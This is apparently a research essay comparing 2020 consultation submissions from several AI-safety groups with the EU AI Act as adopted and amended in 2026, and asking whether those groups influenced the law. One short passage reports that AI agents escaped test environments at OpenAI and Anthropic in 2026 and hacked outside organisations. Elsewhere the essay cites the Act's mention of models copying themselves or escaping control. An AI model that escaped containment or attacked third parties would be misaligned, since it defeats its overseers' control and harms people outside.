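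The Act also sets a higher bar for reporting than either group did. An event counts as a serious incident only if it leads to actual harm, such as death, serious damage to property or a breach of fundamental rights law. If a hospital's AI system recommended a lethal dose and a nurse noticed in time, Article 73 would not require the maker to report it. Both groups would have wanted a record of it, since they included unexpected behaviour that could have caused harm. Near misses are often the most useful reports, because they reveal a fault before it harms anyone.

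### Systems already in use

Belfield and colleagues asked the Commission not to include a "grandfather clause", an exemption for systems already in use when the law took effect. They argued that any system dangerous enough to need an assessment should have one, regardless of its age.

The Commission put such an exemption in its 2021 proposal, and Article 111 of the Act keeps it. A high-risk system that reaches the market before the rules apply is exempt until its design changes significantly. The 2024 text made an exception for systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030. Makers of older general-purpose models get extra time to comply but no exemption.

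The 2026 amendments made the exemption for high-risk systems clearer and arguably wider. The European Parliament and Council explained that it covers a whole type and model of system. If a company lawfully sells one unit before the deadline, it can keep selling identical units afterwards without additional obligations. For example, a company could sell its first copy of a recruitment program in November 2027, a month before the rules for such programs begin, and continue selling the same version for years.

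The exemption is not unusual. EU product laws commonly apply only to goods sold after the laws take effect, since altering older products can be expensive. AI companies update their software often, and a big enough update would end the exemption. But the rule gives companies a reason to leave an old system alone, even when a redesign would make it safer. Clarke and colleagues did not raise the matter in 2021.

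### What the 2026 amendments changed

The Digital Omnibus on AI postponed the requirements for systems on the high-risk list by 16 months, to December 2027, and for AI in regulated products by a year, to August 2028. The postponement does not cover the Act's provisions on self-assessment and incident reporting, but they should have little practical effect until the rules that define high-risk systems apply.

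Parliament and the Council blamed the delay on missing technical standards and slow preparation by member states. The standards are supposed to turn broad requirements, such as "accuracy", into something a maker can measure. In 2021 the Commission expected a large set of them within three to four years. According to European Parliament Research, the EU's standards organisations missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management. The Oxford group's doubts about whether anyone knew how to test AI look well founded, although slow committees may have caused as much of the delay as immature science.

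The amendments also changed some of the duties:

- Machinery with AI inside it will mostly follow the EU's machinery law, to which the Commission must add equivalent AI requirements by August 2028.
- The Commission can limit particular duties for other products if the laws on those products already give the same protection.
- All small and medium-sized companies can use a simpler form of quality management, which the 2024 text reserved for the very smallest.
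- Outside bodies that already certify products under other laws can, under certain conditions, assess the AI in them for 18 months.
- The Commission itself becomes responsible for assessment before sale where a system both needs an outside assessor and falls under the AI Office's supervision.

The last two changes make outside assessment easier to obtain, but they do not extend it to systems whose makers can check themselves.

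### Trials before release

In their final request on assessment, Belfield and colleagues at Cambridge accepted that companies needed some confidential testing while systems were on trial, but wanted it to be limited and coordinated with the independent testing centres. They wrote that a system in a high-risk area "could still cause unacceptable harm" during a pilot.

The AI Act comes close to this for high-risk systems that companies test in the real world. Under Article 60, a company must get the national authority to approve its testing plan. In some countries, it can assume approval if the authority doesn't reply within 30 days. The trial can last six months, with one extension of up to six more. Participants must normally give informed consent, and the company must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. Details of the trial stay confidential unless the company agrees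 to publish them. The main difference from the Cambridge plan is that a public authority supervises the trial instead of a testing centre. The 2026 amendments extended these arrangements beyond the high-risk list to AI in regulated products.

The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a system or model reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. In the summer of 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped from test environments at OpenAI and Anthropic and hacked outside organisations.

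The AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitored the use of their models (Euronews, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026). By 6 December the Commission had not opened a formal investigation. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cited a Bloomberg report that it could do so that month or in January. A spokesperson would say only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

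Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment, even though they happened during internal research. Much may depend on whether the models were already on the market, because the Act exempts research only before that point. The exemption also leaves out real-world testing, but that may not help the Commission, because the Act defines such testing as a trial outside a laboratory or simulation, and these agents were supposed to stay inside one.

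The Cambridge request might not have covered these tests either, because it applied to high-risk areas and the group had listed cybersecurity only as a field for the Commission to consider later. If it had covered them, an outside centre could have asked before the tests began whether the agents could reach the internet.

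## Whether the submissions influenced the law

Parts of the AI Act closely resemble what the researchers asked for in 2020. Crediting them with a particular provision would take evidence of four things:

- The request was absent from the White Paper. Nobody had to persuade the Commission of something it had already proposed.
- Few other respondents made the request. If fifty organisations want the same change, the fifty-first probably makes no difference.
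- The request appeared in the law soon afterwards. The Commission published its proposal ten months after the consultation closed, but a clause added in 2023 could have come from any of the people who had joined the debate by then.
- There is a record of contact or citation. Without one, officials may simply have had the same idea.

This test can miss real influence. If a respondent helps officials resist industry pressure to weaken a plan, as the Cambridge group hoped to, the text shows no sign of that help. Officials also read and hear a great deal that they never cite. A request that fails the test may still have helped, but nobody can show that it did.

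### Who else asked for the same things

The Future of Life Institute, which organised the June 2020 open letter, also sent the Commission detailed comments. Its *Additional Comments on the “White Paper”* asked for the law to distinguish several levels of risk and cited the same two models as the Cambridge group: the German Data Ethics Commission's scheme and the EU's medical device rules. It also asked for the law to cover harm to society. For example, an algorithm might lead each user to buy one unnecessary piece of clothing a year, which hardly matters to that person but adds up across a population.

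The Institute and the Cambridge group both argued that when AI replaces a professional such as a doctor, the professional's legal duties should be "reciprocated by the responsible agent making use of the AI system". The wording is identical, so they probably shared a draft or borrowed from a common source.

Other respondents made similar requests. In *Input on the European Commission White Paper “On Artificial Intelligence”*, Schaake, Appel and colleagues (2020), a group of students and staff at Stanford University, asked for a graded scale of risk and independent assessment. Among the position papers that Renda and colleagues analysed, at least six recommended the German scheme and at least 18 stressed AI's effects on society. At least five large companies and business associations also opposed the White Paper's use of sector to judge risk.

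The table shows which of the four groups included each request in their recommendations.

| Request | Belfield and colleagues (Cambridge) | Centre for the Governance of AI (Oxford) | Future of Life Institute | Schaake and colleagues (Stanford) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two levels of risk | Yes | – | Yes | Yes |
| Harm to society | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| Testing AI systems together | Yes | Yes | – | Yes |
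| Measures against automation bias | Yes | – | – | Yes |
| Disclosure of conflicts of interest | – | Yes | Yes | – |
| Records of computing power | Yes | – | – | – |

According to Renda and colleagues, consumer representatives instead stressed reversing the burden of proof in liability cases, which would make it easier for people harmed by AI to win compensation.

The overlap continued after the Commission published its proposal. The Cambridge group and EDRi (2021), a network of digital-rights organisations, asked in the same month for a change to Article 7 that would let the Commission add whole new areas to the high-risk list. The legislators did not adopt the change.

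### Records of computing power

The best candidate for influence is a phrase about computing power. Belfield and colleagues asked for records of the computing power used to "build, test and validate" AI systems. Ten months later, Annex IV of the 2021 proposal, which lists the technical documents that makers of high-risk systems must prepare, included the "computational resources used to develop, train, test and validate the AI system". The phrase is still in point 2(c) of the adopted annex.

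The similar verbs in the Cambridge researchers' submission and the law are not evidence of influence, because the White Paper had already proposed documenting the methods used to "build, test and validate" systems. The researchers repeated that phrase and added the reference to computing power.

That contribution passes much of the test. The White Paper's list of records omitted computing power, but the first draft of the law included it. None of the other three groups in the table recommended recording it. It is unclear how many of the remaining respondents did, since Renda and colleagues counted 94 position papers that mentioned data and record-keeping but did not break that figure down by type of record.

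However, officials could easily have thought of it themselves. The White Paper described AI as a combination of data, algorithms and computing power, and it already proposed keeping records of the first two. It also gave the resources used to train algorithms as an example of AI's environmental impact. Officials might also have read *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, the April 2020 report from which the Cambridge group took the idea. The Stanford group cited that report too, though for other proposals. It is plausible that the submissions influenced the law here, but the evidence does not establish that they did.

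The Cambridge group meant the records to help outside auditors, but most makers of systems on the Act's high-risk list will assess themselves. No auditor will routinely see their figures, although authorities can ask for them.

In August 2021 Clarke and colleagues asked that the Commission be able to expand the information in the EU's public database of high-risk systems, for example to include computing power or the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model). They now used the proposal's phrase, "develop, train, test and validate". The adopted list of database entries does not include computing power.

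### Automation bias

Automation bias is people's tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. Belfield and colleagues warned that it could get worse as AI improved, because operators who rarely saw an error would be unprepared for one. A human overseer might then serve mainly as someone to blame after an accident. The group suggested three remedies:

- prompting people to check a random sample of the system's outputs
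- setting requirements on how opaque the system could be
- limiting its autonomy or speed outside the environments it was designed for

Article 14 of the 2021 proposal mentioned automation bias, a term the White Paper had not used, and the adopted article still does. The Cambridge group may have influenced this addition, but so may the Stanford group led by Marietje Schaake, which also complained that the White Paper "does not address automation bias" and asked for training on it. Schaake had been a member of the European Parliament until 2019, and her covering letter greeted Margrethe Vestager, the commissioner responsible, by her first name.

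The Commission's own advisers had raised the problem even earlier. In 2018 the Commission set up a High-Level Expert Group of 52 people from universities, companies and civil society. The group's draft checklist of April 2019 included a question about whether companies had safeguards against "overconfidence in or overreliance on" AI at work. The Commission then invited organisations to try out the checklist, and closed the trial in December 2019. Officials therefore knew of the idea before the White Paper appeared. Psychologists had studied automation bias in aircraft cockpits since the 1990s.

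Article 14 also requires less than the Cambridge group wanted. Makers must design a high-risk system so that its overseers can remain aware of automation bias, but do not have to adopt any of the three remedies. Research gives little reason to think that awareness alone is enough.

### Requests that went nowhere

The Centre for the Governance of AI wanted AI products to disclose conflicts of interest with their users. A virtual assistant, for example, might recommend its maker's products over better ones, and the user would have no way of knowing. The Future of Life Institute gave the example of a map service that routes drivers past certain businesses without telling them. The Centre cited a paper on "AI loyalty" whose first author, Anthony Aguirre, had co-founded the Institute, so these two requests were not independent either.

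The AI Act does not require the makers of AI systems to disclose whose interests those systems serve. It does require a chatbot's maker to ensure that users know they are talking to a machine. The Act's rules on conflicts of interest apply to people and organisations, such as the bodies that assess AI systems. The Digital Services Act partly addresses the problem by requiring online platforms to label advertisements and explain the main criteria behind their recommendations.

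The Cambridge group suggested that the Commission later consider airborne swarms, automated trading and cybersecurity as high-risk areas. None of them is a category on the Act's high-risk list. The Act leaves AI in civilian drones mostly to aviation law, does not apply to military systems, and has no special provision for swarms. The legislators also did not adopt the passage on professional duties that the Cambridge group shared with the Future of Life Institute.

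### Contacts with the Commission

The Cambridge researchers had access to officials. In August 2021 Clarke and colleagues wrote that they had had "many useful discussions with the Commission". They had also spoken at the October 2020 assembly of the AI Alliance, the Commission's forum for consulting the public and experts on AI, in a session chaired by the Commission official Eric Badique. Officials were still preparing the proposal then, so the session came early enough to influence it.

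It is hard to infer much from these meetings, because Clarke and colleagues did not say what they discussed or whether anyone changed their mind. They also mentioned the meetings while introducing themselves to the Commission, when most people would stress their good relations.

The researchers also had an earlier chance to influence the Commission, when they and hundreds of others commented on the expert group's draft ethics guidelines. One of the group's 52 members was Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer and investor who had co-founded both Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Future of Life Institute. Ideas from existential-risk research may have influenced the Commission through him before anyone wrote a submission on the White Paper.

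Belfield himself thought the expert group mattered. In *Activism by the AI Community* (2020), published the month before the White Paper, he noted that Vestager had strongly indicated that the coming regulation would build on the group's work. The European Commission later gave a similar account in its impact assessment. The two submissions were a small part of the input to which it traced the proposal: the expert group's guidelines, a trial of the checklist with over 350 organisations, the White Paper consultation, more than 130 comments on a later outline, and workshops.

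Research on the consultation does not establish whether the submissions influenced the law. *AI Regulation in the European Union* (2023) used the responses to compare what companies, NGOs, academics and others wanted from the law. That kind of study can show who agreed with whom, but not whose arguments changed the draft.

### Why the EU regulated general-purpose AI

The case that the 2020 submissions influenced the law is weak for general-purpose AI, although both groups saw the problem early. The Commission left it out of its 2021 proposal, and legislators added duties for model makers only later, when many other people were demanding them.

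The first steps came before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so ChatGPT cannot explain them. After Slovenia's draft article of 2021, France proposed stronger rules when it chaired the Council's meetings in the first half of 2022. In August 2022, *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) discussed how "something similar to the French presidency's proposal" might affect companies outside Europe. It also suggested that businesses adapting a general model for high-risk uses might require its maker to comply by contract, even if the law did not.

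The Future of Life Institute was already campaigning on the issue by then and is a more plausible influence than either 2020 submission. In March 2023 it published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. The next month, twelve members of the European Parliament who were working on the Act replied with an open letter. They rejected some of the Institute's more alarming statements but agreed that powerful AI needed political attention, and they promised rules tailored to it. The records of contact described above include no comparable public response to the 2020 submissions.

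Even so, the Institute was one of several groups trying to shape the Act. AI Now, a New York research institute that focuses on present harms such as discrimination and corporate power, had also commented on the White Paper. In April 2023 it published a brief, backed by more than 50 experts, arguing that the Act should cover general-purpose AI throughout its development. People with different views on extinction risk could agree that a model's maker should bear some responsibility even when its customers are the ones who put the model to risky uses.

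Others pushed for weaker rules. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) describes lobbying by large technology companies, the German open-source group LAION and the French president, Emmanuel Macron, who wanted exemptions for open-source developers such as the French company Mistral. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct instead of binding rules for the underlying models. Parliament insisted on binding duties, and the final deal included them.

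The early drafts gave legislators text to build on, and ChatGPT made the subject urgent. These two factors and Parliament's insistence explain most of the outcome. The 2020 submissions may have prepared some officials for the argument, but the rules could well have been the same without the submissions.

### Did existential-risk groups have too much influence?

*AI Safety* (2024) argues that enthusiasm for AI safety had a "latent influence" on the Act and drew attention away from the less visible harm that opaque systems do to people. Its evidence includes a December 2023 press release in which Parliament announced a deal to ensure that AI in Europe "is safe, respects fundamental rights and democracy". In the paper's reading, "safe" had come to describe the technology more than the people it affects.

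The press release is poor evidence of a change. In April 2021, well before ChatGPT, the European Commission set the objective that AI systems be "safe and respect fundamental rights". The legislators also strengthened the protection of rights during the negotiations, for example by requiring public bodies and some companies to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before using it.

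A passage in the Act's introduction supports the criticism better. It lists possible systemic risks from general-purpose models, including that they could copy themselves, escape human control or make chemical or biological weapons easier to obtain. Existential-risk researchers had worried about such dangers for years. But the legislators attributed the list to "international approaches", and by the time they finished negotiating, governments had discussed similar risks at the Bletchley Park summit in Britain. The 2020 submissions barely mentioned these dangers. If existential-risk researchers helped to get them into the Act, they probably did so during the 2023 debates.
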